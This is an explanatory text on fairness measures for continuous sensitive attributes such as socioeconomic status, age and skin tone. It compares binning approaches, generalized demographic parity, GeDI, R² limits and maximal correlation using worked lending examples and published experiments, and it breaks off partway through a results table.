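If default cuts can hide a disparity, an analyst might instead search for the cuts that reveal the most. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, propose a method for this called FairGroups. The user chooses the number of groups, K. For each possible way of cutting the attribute, let p₁, …, p_K be the groups' shares of the population, and let d₁, …, d_K be each group's rate of favourable outcomes minus the overall rate. FairGroups looks for the cuts that maximize

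p₁d₁² + p₂d₂² + … + p_K d_K²,

which is the variance of the outcome rate between groups. The shares prevent the method from picking out a tiny group with an extreme rate. With two groups, the formula reduces to π(1 − π) × gap², where π is the share of people in one of them. The first factor is largest when the groups are equal in size.

To find the best cuts, the algorithm divides the attribute into a fine grid, then calculates and stores the outcome rate for people between each pair of grid points. It then tries every combination of cuts, using the stored rates so that it doesn't have to count the same people again. With 100 grid intervals and six groups, there are about 71.5 million combinations.

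Shilova and colleagues also tested a faster approximation that uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group grid intervals with similar rates. Each group is guaranteed to be an unbroken interval only if the rate moves in one direction along the attribute. The lender that favours the middle approves 20% of both the poorest and the richest applicants, so K-means would put them in one group.

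Each group is meant to contain people who face a similar level of discrimination, which is realistic when the true level changes in steps along the attribute. Shilova and colleagues simulated 50,000 people with five such steps, with success rates from 10% to 90%, and tested whether the methods could recover them. They measured this with the Rand index, the share of all pairs of people for which the recovered and true groupings agree on whether the two belong in the same group. FairGroups scored 0.99 when people were spread evenly along the attribute and 0.97 when they were concentrated in the middle. K-means scored 0.97 and 0.80 in the same two cases.

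The example lender's approval rate has no steps for FairGroups to find. The gap between the two groups is 0.30 wherever the single cut falls, so the criterion is largest when the groups are equal in size. FairGroups would therefore cut at the median and return the same two bins that caused the problem. Asking for more groups helps, since five equal bins account for 96% of the variance in this lender's approval rate, compared with 75% for two. But Shilova and colleagues leave choosing the best number of groups, K, to future work.

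### Skin tone

Shilova and colleagues tried the method on skin tone, which researchers often divide into "lighter" and "darker" or into the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology. They used 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and estimated skin tone on a continuous scale with proprietary software. They trained a model to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive", a label they chose as an illustration because it is known to be biased. On average, the darker a woman's skin, the less often the model predicted the label. For the darkest skin tones, the disparity was significantly larger in the model's predictions than in the annotators' labels.

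With the usual cut between lighter and darker skin, both groups' rates were close to the overall average, so an auditor could have concluded that the model was fair. Moving the cut to where FairGroups placed it revealed a clear disparity. Shilova and colleagues also used two dimensions, lightness and hue, to compare four default groups with four chosen by FairGroups. In one corner of the colour space, the default group's rate was again close to the average, while the rate for the corresponding FairGroups group was about 20 points below average.

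| Groups | Default cuts | FairGroups |
|---|---|---|
| Two, by lightness | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| Six, by a one-dimensional measure of skin tone | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Four, by lightness and hue | 0.054 | 0.084 |

The table gives the criterion's value for each grouping. Shilova and colleagues call these values variances, but they may be standard deviations. For two groups, a variance of 0.045 would require the groups' rates to differ by at least 42 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with their other results, where both rates were supposedly close to the average. A standard deviation of 0.045 could come from a difference as small as 9 points. The groupings rank the same either way.

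A method that searches for the largest disparity will always find some, even in noise, so its cuts need testing on new data. Shilova and colleagues applied the six-group cuts from CelebA to 26,906 photographs from a second collection, FFHQ. The cuts scored 0.090 there, almost as much as the 0.093 for cuts chosen on FFHQ. The disparity is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in one sample, although both tests used the same model.

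The groups also proved useful for repair. Shilova and colleagues adjusted the model's scores group by group so that the groups' score distributions became more alike. They then measured the remaining dependence on skin tone by maximal correlation, which needs no groups:

| Groups used for the repair | Accuracy | Maximal correlation with skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 79.3% | 0.126 |
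| Fitzpatrick scale | 78.2% | 0.095 |
| K-means | 78.3% | 0.065 |
| FairGroups | 78.1% | 0.039 |

All three repairs lowered accuracy by about one point, but the one based on FairGroups removed 69% of the measured dependence, compared with 25% for the one based on the Fitzpatrick scale. This is good evidence that better cuts make a better repair. Cliffs may remain, because the repair still treats people differently on either side of each boundary, and Shilova and colleagues did not measure what happens there.

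For SES, the main obstacle is the number of dimensions. FairGroups can cut only one attribute into intervals or two into rectangles. An analyst could use it on income, or on income and education together, but not on income, education, occupation and wealth, since the number of possible cells multiplies with each component. An index would reduce the components to one dimension, but people's order on it would depend on the weights, as it did for Ana and Ben.

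### Binning income to keep racial shares even

Recent work on "unbiased binning" addresses a different problem, in which the sensitive attribute is race, a categorical variable, and income is just another variable in the data. Organizations often bin a variable such as income before they share a dataset, to protect privacy or reduce noise. If one racial group earns less on average, its members end up concentrated in the lowest bins, and the bin label becomes a proxy for race. The goal in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) is to place the cuts so that every bin has the same racial make-up as the whole dataset.

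Asudeh and colleagues illustrate this with 16 people sorted by income, eight from each of two groups. Four bins of four people are unbalanced, since the lowest contains three people from one group and one from the other. To find balanced bins, the algorithm moves up the list and marks each point at which the people so far are split evenly, as in the whole dataset. Cuts between balanced bins can only fall at these points, which come after the 6th, 8th, 12th and 14th person. The algorithm then picks the cuts that keep the bins as similar in size as possible, which gives bins of six, two, four and four people. If the analyst allows bins to deviate from an even split by up to 17 percentage points, bins of five, three, four and four become possible.

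It is often impossible to cut an attribute into bins that all have exactly the same share of each group. Asudeh and colleagues tried to do this for men and women when binning loan amounts in German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers. No exact solution existed in about a third of their trials, or in nearly 60% when they used more bins. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, they always found a solution, usually with bins of almost equal size.

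They also trained a logistic regression to predict risky loans from binned age, loan amount and loan duration. When they roughly halved the imbalance in the bins, the gap between men and women in the model's predictions fell from 5.5 points to 0.5, and accuracy rose from 67% to 70%. An accuracy of 70% is unimpressive here, because about 70% of the borrowers in German Credit are good risks and a model that labelled everyone a good risk would do equally well. The F1-score, which measures how well the model identifies the risky loans on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.18. The small gap is also limited evidence of fairness, since any model that flags few people of either sex will show one. Asudeh and colleagues stress that balanced bins do not guarantee fair decisions later on.

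*Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) applied fair binning to 103,481 mortgage applications from the Chicago area in 2023. The average income was $99,000 for Black applicants and $139,000 for white applicants. When income was cut into five bins of equal size, a racial group's share of a bin differed from its overall share by up to 9.6 percentage points. Because the data had seven racial categories, the algorithm found no solution that kept this gap within 3, 4 or 5 points. It found one with a limit of 8 points, a small improvement, but the bins then differed from equal size by 29% on average.

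The new bins did not change the main result. Rathod and colleagues searched the data for combinations of characteristics that often occurred with a denial, and found the same three rules under both sets of bins. All three involved a high debt-to-income ratio, which was not rebinned.

They then grouped applicants by income, loan amount, debt ratio and loan-to-value ratio into five clusters and compared approval rates within each. In 10 of 45 comparisons, a group's approval rate was less than 80% of the reference group's, and all ten involved race. In one cluster, lenders denied 45% of 2,146 Black applicants and 20% of white applicants, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The lowest ratio, 0.25, comes from only 34 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants, of whom lenders approved two. Four of the ten flagged groups had fewer than 50 members.

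Rathod and colleagues conclude that the racial disparities persist among financially similar applicants, though they acknowledge that the data contain no credit scores. But their clusters are also bins, and applicants in the same bin can still differ financially. The cluster with the 45% and 20% denial rates contains 15,680 applicants, with an average income of $104,000. If the Black applicants in it tended to have lower incomes or higher debts than the white applicants, part of the gap in denial rates would reflect that difference.

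Income bins with even racial shares make income less informative about race, but an analyst whose sensitive attribute is SES can't use them to tell how the lender treats poor applicants compared with rich ones.

### Audits and legal thresholds

Binning remains popular for good reasons. An auditor can check a table of approval rates by income fifth with a calculator, and a rejected applicant can understand it. Sometimes the auditor has to use bins because the data are already binned. The mortgage records that Rathod and colleagues used, for example, report many applicants' debt-to-income ratios only as ranges, such as 20% to 30%. Bins also suit decision rules that have a threshold. If a lender rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000, a cut at $30,000 shows the effect of the rule better than a smooth curve would.

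Some laws set their own thresholds, especially for age. The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 or over, and the age claims against Workday fall under that act, according to the University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau allows lenders to reserve reverse mortgages, which are loans secured on the borrower's home, for people aged 62 or over. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* is more flexible and defines an age group as people of a particular age or in any range of ages. In an example from its explanatory notes, a 21-year-old does not belong to the same age group as "people in their forties" when the group is defined that way, but does when it is defined as "under fifty".

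The threshold that determines who can bring a legal claim doesn't necessarily determine which groups to compare. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017), plaintiffs over 50 argued that a company's dismissal of around a hundred salaried employees in 2009 had fallen disproportionately on people their age. The company had treated employees in their forties well, so comparing everyone over 40 with everyone under 40 would have hidden the disparity. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit called age "a continuous variable", held that the legal line at 40 does not make it two-valued, and allowed the comparison at 50. Three other appeals courts had ruled the opposite way.

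The company objected that plaintiffs could now pick whichever age groups produced the result they wanted. The plaintiffs' expert had tested five age groups, and nearly all the tests showed a statistically significant difference. But each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, and the expert's findings were not significant at the resulting threshold of 0.01. The expert replied that he had tried a few natural cut-offs to confirm one pattern and had not searched for one that happened to give a significant result. The Third Circuit ruled that the missing correction did not automatically disqualify his evidence, and told the trial judge to reconsider it. It also noted that experts can avoid the problem by using statistical models that treat age as continuous.

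The court quoted two checks from a textbook on discrimination statistics that would also suit SES: whether the result holds at several different cuts, and whether the analyst can justify the cuts independently of the data. The second check is harder for SES than for age because few laws set a threshold. The first would reveal the disparities left by the lender's repair at the median. The lender approves 50% of applicants in each half, but an auditor who divided the same applicants into quarters would find rates of 42.5%, 57.5%, 42.5% and 57.5%.

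## How can average outcomes be compared along a continuous attribute?

A table of approval rates by income bin approximates a curve called the *conditional mean*, which gives the average prediction for people at each value of the attribute. *Mean demographic parity* requires this curve to be flat. An analyst can therefore measure unfairness by how far the curve departs from a flat line, without dividing people into groups.

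Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, explain why someone might want only the averages to match. A job site may want to recommend equal salaries on average to people of all demographic profiles. Full demographic parity would also require the same spread of salaries across profiles, even if some people accept lower pay for flexible hours or a short commute. Enforcing full parity could make the recommendations less useful to everyone.

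As with two groups, equal average scores can lead to unequal approval rates. Suppose a lender gives every poor applicant a score of 0.5, half of the rich applicants 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both groups, but a cut-off of 0.6 approves half of the rich and none of the poor. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) warns that equal conditional means do not generally imply demographic parity when the attribute is continuous. Equal means do imply parity for yes-or-no decisions, because the approval rate at a given income fully determines the distribution of decisions at that income. The lender can therefore avoid the problem by comparing average decisions across incomes instead of average scores.

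### Generalized demographic parity

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, measure the departure from a flat curve by its average size. If m(a) is the conditional mean at the value a, and M is the mean over everybody, then *generalized demographic parity* (GDP) is

GDP = E|m(A) − M|,

where E stands for the average over people. GDP is zero exactly when mean demographic parity holds, and for approval rates it cannot exceed 0.5.

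With two groups, GDP is the ordinary gap multiplied by a constant. Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' shares of the population, so that M = p₀m(0) + p₁m(1). The first group's distance from M is then p₁ × gap and the second group's is p₀ × gap, which gives

GDP = p₀ × p₁ × gap + p₁ × p₀ × gap = 2 × P(A = 0) × P(A = 1) × gap.

For groups of equal size, GDP is half the gap.

The example lender approves a share 0.2 + 0.6u of applicants at SES percentile u, and 50% overall. The average distance between u and the median is 0.25, so the lender's GDP is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Binning the applicants hardly changes this figure, which is 0.15 with two or ten equal bins and 0.144 with five. In contrast, the gap between the top and bottom bins rises from 0.30 with two bins to 0.54 with ten.

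GDP also measures the disparity that remains after the lender's two-group repair. The gap between the halves is now zero, but approval still rises from 35% to 65% within each half. The average distance from 50% is 7.5 percentage points, so GDP is 0.075, half its original value.

Because GDP is an average, it can be small even when a few people are treated very badly. If a lender rejected everyone in the poorest 5% and approved half of all other applicants, the gap would be 0.50, but GDP would be only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.05, a third of the example lender's value. GDP also doesn't depend on the order of the attribute's values. The lender that approves 80% of applicants at the median and 20% at either extreme has the same GDP, 0.15, as the lender that favours the rich. An auditor needs to look at the curve itself to tell the two apart.

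### Estimating the curve from a sample

An analyst has to estimate the conditional mean before computing GDP. A dataset typically contains at most one person at any exact value of a continuous attribute (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025, *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*), so the estimate at that value has to use data from people with similar values. Jiang and colleagues compare two ways of doing this.

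*Histogram estimation* is ordinary binning. GDP is then the average distance between the bin means and the overall mean, weighted by the number of people in each bin. The drawback is that a tiny change in someone's income can move them into another bin.

*Kernel estimation* instead computes a weighted average around each value, giving more weight to people closer to it. Suppose an analyst estimates the approval rate at the median, with weights that fall steadily from 1 to 0 over ten percentiles. Applicants at the 48th, 50th and 53rd percentiles get weights of 0.8, 1 and 0.7. If these are the only applicants nearby, and the lender rejected only the one at the 50th, the estimated rate is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2.5, or 60%. The analyst repeats this at many points along the scale and averages the estimates' distances from the overall approval rate, giving more weight to points where more people are.

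Both methods require a choice of *bandwidth*, the width of the bins or of the weighting window. A wide bandwidth blurs real differences between people, while a narrow one leaves too few people in each average. For histogram estimation with bandwidth h and N people, the squared error in a local average is at most of the order

h² + 1/(Nh).

The first term comes from blurring and the second from chance. Their sum is smallest when h shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), and the squared error then shrinks as N^(−2/3).

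Kernel estimation does better because its weights are symmetric. If the curve is rising, people just above the target value push the estimate up about as much as those just below push it down. Blurring then comes only from the curve's bend and from uneven numbers of people on the two sides, so the first term falls to h⁴. The best bandwidth becomes proportional to N^(−1/5), and the squared error shrinks as N^(−4/5). Collecting a hundred times as much data reduces the typical error by a factor of about 4.6 with a histogram, about 6.3 with a kernel, and 10 for the gap between two fixed groups.

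The faster rate depends on a smooth curve. Jiang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the curve is smooth and never steeper than some fixed limit, and their proof for the kernel estimator uses second derivatives, so the slope must also change smoothly. The repaired lender does not meet these conditions, since its approval rate drops from 65% to 35% at the median. A kernel estimate there would mix applicants from both sides and give a rate near 50%, which looks perfectly fair, so it would tend to understate the unfairness near the median.

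Chance has the opposite effect, because GDP counts random deviations above or below the mean as unfairness. If a fair lender approves each of 2,000 applicants with a probability of 50%, its histogram GDP averages about 0.01 with two bins, 0.03 with ten and 0.09 with a hundred. The gap between the highest and lowest approval rates among a hundred bins is much larger, averaging 0.55, but an analyst still needs to know the number of bins to interpret a GDP of 0.09.

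Jiang and colleagues tested both estimators on two simulated populations whose GDP they could calculate exactly (about 0.40 and 1/48). The histogram's error depended heavily on the bandwidth, and the kernel's much less so. With the best bandwidth for each, the kernel's error also fell faster as the sample grew.

### Training with a GDP penalty

A lender can use generalized demographic parity (GDP) as the fairness penalty when it trains a model. Jiang and colleagues tested this penalty on the Adult dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute, and on the Communities and Crime dataset, with the percentage of Black residents. They compared the kernel version of the penalty with the histogram version, a penalty based on maximal correlation, and *adversarial debiasing*. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to guess the sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions, and trains the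 first model to make the attribute harder to guess.

The kernel penalty gave the best trade-off between accuracy and generalized demographic parity (GDP) on both datasets. On Adult, it was more than one percentage point more accurate than the alternatives when GDP was below 0.02. On Communities and Crime, it reduced the average prediction error by more than 2%. Adversarial debiasing and maximal correlation did worse when the researchers first split the attribute into two groups. Training with the GDP penalties took less than half as long as training with adversarial debiasing.

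Jiang and colleagues then predicted the field of work of users of Pokec, a Slovak social network, again with age as the sensitive attribute. In two samples of about 67,000 users each, and with three types of model, the kernel penalty cut GDP by at least 80% and lowered accuracy by 2%. The competing methods lost more accuracy and were less stable, and a heavier penalty sometimes increased GDP.

These comparisons favour the kernel penalty because Jiang and colleagues also used the kernel estimate of GDP to score the results. Maximal correlation and adversarial debiasing are designed to achieve independence, which is stricter than equal averages, so a model could lose accuracy in meeting that stricter goal without improving its GDP score. The experiments show that the penalty reduces GDP efficiently, but not that it produces the fairest model in a wider sense.

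The paper also proves a theorem connecting GDP to adversarial debiasing. With the attribute scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the adversary scored by 1 minus its average error, the best adversary's score is never below GDP. But an adversary that always predicts 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so the best score is at least 0.5, and GDP never exceeds 0.5. The inequality therefore holds for every model, however unfair, and gives no reason to expect that lowering the adversary's score will lower GDP.

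### Generalized Disparate Impact

*Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2025) lists two generalizations of demographic parity to continuous attributes, GDP and *Generalized Disparate Impact* (GeDI), and leaves the choice of fairness measure to the system's designer. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) proposed GeDI in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, partly because they found maximal correlation hard to interpret and prone to overfitting.

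GeDI describes the curve with a formula chosen in advance. The analyst picks some functions of the attribute, usually its powers a, a², …, aᵏ, and finds the combination

c₀ + c₁a + c₂a² + … + c_k aᵏ

that comes closest to the predictions in the least-squares sense. GeDI of order k is then the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, leaving out the constant:

GeDI = |c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_k|.

First-order GeDI is the steepness of the best-fitting straight line. For the example lender it is 0.60, the same as the slope index of inequality, and it falls to 0.15 after the repair. With two groups coded 0 and 1, the line passes through both group averages, so first-order GeDI equals the ordinary gap between them.

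Giuliani and colleagues designed GeDI to be sensitive to the scale of the outcome. Suppose one bank's credit limits rise in a straight line from $2,000 for its poorest customers to $10,000 for its richest, and a second bank's rise from $5,600 to $6,400. Status and credit limit are perfectly correlated at both banks, so the two are equally unfair by any measure based on correlation. First-order GeDI is $8,000 for the first bank and $800 for the second, which better reflects what the customers experience. GDP also differs between the banks, at $2,000 and $200.

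GeDI also lets the analyst choose which kinds of dependence to allow. A "coarse" constraint limits the sum of the coefficients, while a "fine" one limits each coefficient. A fine constraint could, for example, allow a slight straight-line relationship between age and insurance premiums but forbid any curve. Such a rule is easy to explain to a customer or a regulator.

Giuliani and colleagues made the smallest changes to the outcomes in the Adult and Communities and Crime datasets that met a limit of 20% of the original first-order GeDI. They then measured the remaining disparity with various numbers of bins. Adding higher powers to the constraint usually reduced this disparity, most consistently in the fine version. A straight-line constraint had therefore left some curved disparities in place.

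In a second set of experiments, they trained models under the same limit. The table shows the results for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, under the coarse constraint. Each cell gives the value without the constraint, then with it. GeDI is shown as a percentage of its level in the original data. Performance is accuracy on Adult and, on Communities and Crime, the share of the variation in crime rates that the model explains.

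| Data and sensitive attribute | Performance on new data | GeDI, training data | GeDI, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 86% → 85% | 88% → 35% | 88% → 34% |
| Adult, age | 86% → 83% | 359% → 86% | 359% → 90% |
| Communities, race in two groups | 63% → 54% | 103% → 21% | 105% → 27% |
| Communities, percentage Black | 63% → 49% | 167% → 22% | 209% → 92% |

The constraint worked much better for two groups than for continuous attributes. With the percentage of Black residents as the attribute, the model came close to the 20% limit on its training data but reached 92% on new data, and it lost more than a fifth of its predictive performance. With age, it exceeded the limit even in training. Giuliani and colleagues explain that the unconstrained models had added to the disparity in the data, so meeting the limit required very large changes.

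Some of the difference in GeDI between training and new data may come from unstable coefficients rather than unfair predictions. For the continuous attributes, Giuliani and colleagues used powers up to the fifth, which are so closely correlated that a small change in the data can produce large coefficients of opposite sign. These coefficients nearly cancel in the fitted curve, but GeDI adds up their absolute values.

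### A U-shaped approval rate

Suppose a lender approves a share (2u − 1)² of applicants at percentile u. It approves everyone at the very bottom and the very top, nobody at the median, and a third of applicants overall. (A lender that combined a subsidized scheme for the poor with a preference for the rich might produce a milder version of this pattern.)

The approval rate is one third both above and below the median, so the gap between the two halves is zero. First-order GeDI is also zero because the best-fitting straight line through a symmetric U is flat. GDP is 4/(9√3), or about 0.26, which is higher than the original lender's 0.15.

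Second-order GeDI can detect the U because it includes a squared term. Multiplying out the approval rate gives

(2u − 1)² = 1 − 4u + 4u²,

so GeDI is 4 + 4 = 8. But suppose the analyst measures status from the median instead of from the bottom, using v = u − 0.5. The same approval rate is now 4v², and GeDI falls to 4. If percentiles run from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, it is about 0.04. None of these changes affects a single applicant, and the fitted curve is the same in every case.

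This is a serious drawback for SES, which has no natural zero or unit. Giuliani and colleagues compare a model's GeDI with that of the original data, which removes the effect of the unit for first-order GeDI. The problem remains for higher orders, because changing the unit affects each power differently and changing the origin mixes them. A regulator that limited second-order GeDI would also have to specify how lenders must code the attribute. GDP avoids this problem because it depends only on the height of the curve and the number of people at each point.

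### Limiting the explained variance

An older approach measures how much of the variation in a model's predictions the sensitive attribute explains. *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints* (Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues, 2018) requires this share, known as R², to stay below a limit ε that the user sets between 0 and 1. With a single attribute, R² is the square of its ordinary correlation with the predictions. With several attributes, such as income and education, R² is the share explained by their best linear combination.

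Among the example lender's yes-or-no decisions, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The straight line from 20% to 80% has a variance of 0.6² / 12 = 0.03, so SES explains 12% of the variation. The table adds R² to the other measures for the four lenders discussed so far:

| Lender | Gap at the median | GDP | First-order GeDI | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 12% |
| After the two-group repair | 0 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.75% |
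| Favours the middle | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| Favours both extremes | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0% |

In this linear form, R² can miss nonlinear relationships, as first-order GeDI can. It is zero for the lender that favours both extremes, but adding u² as a second attribute raises it to 40%. Unlike second-order GeDI, this figure does not depend on the unit or origin of the scale. But R² does not measure the size of the differences, so the two banks with very different credit limits would both score 100%.

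To build a model that meets the limit, Komiyama and colleagues first use the sensitive attributes to predict every other variable and keep only the residuals, the part of each variable that the attributes can't predict. They then fit a linear model to the sensitive attributes and the residuals, making it as accurate as possible subject to R² ≤ ε. The sensitive attributes cannot contribute to the predictions when ε = 0, and there is no constraint when ε = 1.

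Optimization is difficult because the average of two acceptable models may be unacceptable. Suppose a sensitive attribute and one remainder each have a variance of 1. A model that gives them weights of 1 and 2 has an R² of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and so does a model with weights of 1 and −2. Averaging the two models gives weights of 1 and 0, which raises R² to 100%. Standard optimization methods are designed for problems where this cannot happen. Komiyama and colleagues proved that they could convert the problem into one that standard software solves exactly.

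They also developed a version that transforms the attributes in many nonlinear ways, so that the limit can cover a model that treats the young and the old worse than people in between. On data about communities and about young Americans' incomes, the nonlinear methods predicted no better than the linear one at the same level of fairness. The nonlinear methods did clearly better on data about reoffending and about law students' grades. Transforming the sensitive attributes as well helped only on the law student data, where those attributes were race and age.

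Petrulionyte and colleagues simulated data in which one input's average rose and fell in a wave as the sensitive attribute increased, with no linear correlation between the two. A penalty based on linear R² could not detect this disparity, so it did not achieve the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal averages. They also note that Komiyama and colleagues' software requires each person's sensitive attributes when it makes a prediction. A lender using this software would have to collect applicants' SES and include it in every decision, even if the purpose was to limit the influence of SES.

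Recent papers still use the explained-variance limit. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (2021) replaces the difficult optimization with a ridge penalty, a standard way of shrinking a model's coefficients. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) applies the limit to estimated sensitive attributes, which could help a lender that does not know its applicants' SES. The limit then controls only how much predictions depend on the estimated SES, so a poor estimate could leave much of their dependence on actual SES in place.

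## How can unfairness beyond the average be measured?

Suppose a lender's credit scores average 50 at every level of socioeconomic status (SES) but vary more among richer applicants. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, rises steadily from 5 at the bottom of the SES scale to 20 at the top. This could happen if poorer applicants had thin credit records, which gave the model little reason to move their scores away from the average. If the scores at each level follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the share of applicants above a cut-off is:

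| SES percentile | Standard deviation | Above 70 | Above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.003% | 99.997% |
| 25th | 8.75 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 50th | 12.5 | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| 75th | 16.25 | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| 100th | 20 | 15.9% | 84.1% |

With a cut-off of 70, the lender approves about 16% of the richest applicants and one in 32,000 of the poorest. Yet the scores satisfy mean demographic parity, so generalized demographic parity (GDP) and Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI), computed from the scores, are both zero. With a cut-off of 30, the poorest applicants are the most likely to be approved, and with a cut-off of 50, all applicants have the same chance of approval.

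An auditor could compute GDP from the decisions instead of the scores, but the result would hold for only one cut-off. Lenders change their cut-offs, and many also use scores to set interest rates and credit limits. To cover every use of the score, the auditor needs a measure that is zero only when the score is independent of SES.

### Maximal correlation

The ordinary correlation between score and SES is zero in this example, because no straight line fits the pattern. But if the auditor replaces each score with its distance from 50, that distance tends to grow with status, and its correlation with the SES percentile is 0.40. *Maximal correlation* is the result of searching for the transformations that make such a correlation as large as possible:

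HGR(U, V) = the largest value of corr(f(U), g(V)) over all functions f and g.

The abbreviation comes from Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, who developed the measure. The measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is at least 0.40 for this lender.

HGR is zero only if scores and SES are independent. To see why, let f be 1 for scores above some cut-off and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 for applicants in some SES band and 0 otherwise. These two variables are uncorrelated only if the approval rate is the same inside and outside the band. With a cut-off of 70, for example, the lender approves 10.8% of the richer half and 1.7% of the poorer half, which gives a correlation of 0.19. If HGR is zero, every such pair is uncorrelated, so for any cut-off, the approval rate is the same in every band.

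For yes-or-no decisions, HGR adds little to the conditional mean. Transforming a two-valued decision only relabels it, so HGR² is the share of the variation in decisions that SES explains when the approval curve can take any shape. HGR, which here depends only on the approval curve, is 0.35 for the original example lender, 0.17 after the two-group repair, 0.35 for the lender that favours the middle and 0.63 for the lender that favours both extremes. HGR adds new information when the output is a score, a price or a salary.

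The same measure also works for equalized odds if the analyst computes it among people with the same true outcome, as *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* proposes. Petrulionyte and colleagues deliberately aim only for equal averages, so the scores in the opening example would meet their criterion.

### A penalty based on singular values

A computer cannot try every possible function. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, avoided the search by using a result that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1975. It applies first to variables with a few categories. For each combination of categories, divide its probability by the square root of the product of the two categories' own probabilities. For the lender that approves 35% of one group and 65% of another equally large group, the approved share of the first group is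 0.175 of all applicants, and 0.175 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35. The full table is:

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Second group | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Any such table has *singular values*, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest is always 1, and the second largest is HGR. Here HGR is 0.30, equal to the gap between the groups. If both groups had an approval rate of 50%, every entry would be 0.5 and HGR would be zero.

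For categorical variables, software can compute these values exactly. *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) used maximal correlation as a penalty on the German Credit, Adult and Bank datasets. This penalty reduced accuracy less than penalties based on ordinary correlation or on a kernel measure of dependence.

A continuous attribute has no finite table, so Mary and colleagues penalize an upper bound on HGR², the *chi-square divergence*, χ². With a finite table, the analyst computes χ² by squaring every entry, adding the squares and subtracting 1. For the lender above, χ² is 0.09, which equals 0.30². With more categories there are more singular values, and χ² is the sum of the squares of all of them except the first. It is therefore never smaller than HGR², and reducing it to zero also reduces HGR to zero. For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum.

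The integral requires an estimate of how probable each combination of score and SES is. According to *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019), Mary and colleagues made this estimate by smoothing over nearby data points with a Gaussian kernel, whose width they set with a standard formula. The penalty works on small batches of data, so it suits neural networks. Mary and colleagues reported that it compared well with existing methods on two-valued attributes and could also protect continuous ones. They mention financial status as one it could protect without thresholds.

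### Two networks against the lender's model

The published version of *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020) estimates HGR directly with two neural networks. One transforms the model's predictions and the other transforms the sensitive attribute. For each batch of data, the algorithm rescales both outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that their average product is their correlation. Throughout training, it alternates between adjusting the two networks to raise this correlation and adjusting the lender's model to lower it while keeping predictions accurate.

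Grari and colleagues first tried this on invented household insurance data. The cost of a policy depended on the size of the home and the age of the building. Homes were largest for policyholders aged 40 and smaller for both younger and older ones, so cost had no linear correlation with the policyholder's age. As they increased the weight λ of the penalty, the predictions flattened towards about €226 at every age:

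| λ | HGR with age | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1,229 | €35 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 1,476 | €38 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1,861 | €43 |
| 125 | 0.05 | 1,938 | €44 |

The first reduction in HGR added the least error for its size, as HGR fell by more than half while squared error rose by 20%. But in this example the average price rises and falls with age, so GDP would also have detected the disparity, and the experiment shows HGR's advantage only over ordinary correlation.

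Grari and colleagues then used three real datasets. The first covers about 74,000 US census tracts, with child poverty as the outcome and the percentage of women as the sensitive attribute. The second contains 36,311 French motor insurance records, with claim cost and the driver's age. The third is Communities and Crime, with an ethnic group's share of the population. They set the penalty weights so that the fair models had similar errors, and averaged the results over five runs:

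| Data | Measure | No penalty | Two networks | Mary's penalty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census tracts | Squared error | 0.274 | 0.526 | 0.541 | 0.537 |
| | HGR | 0.212 | 0.057 | 0.075 | 0.058 |
| | Binned disparity | 0.059 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Motor insurance | Squared error | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| | HGR | 0.201 | 0.072 | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| | Binned disparity | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
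| Communities | Squared error | 0.384 | 0.781 | 0.778 | 0.782 |
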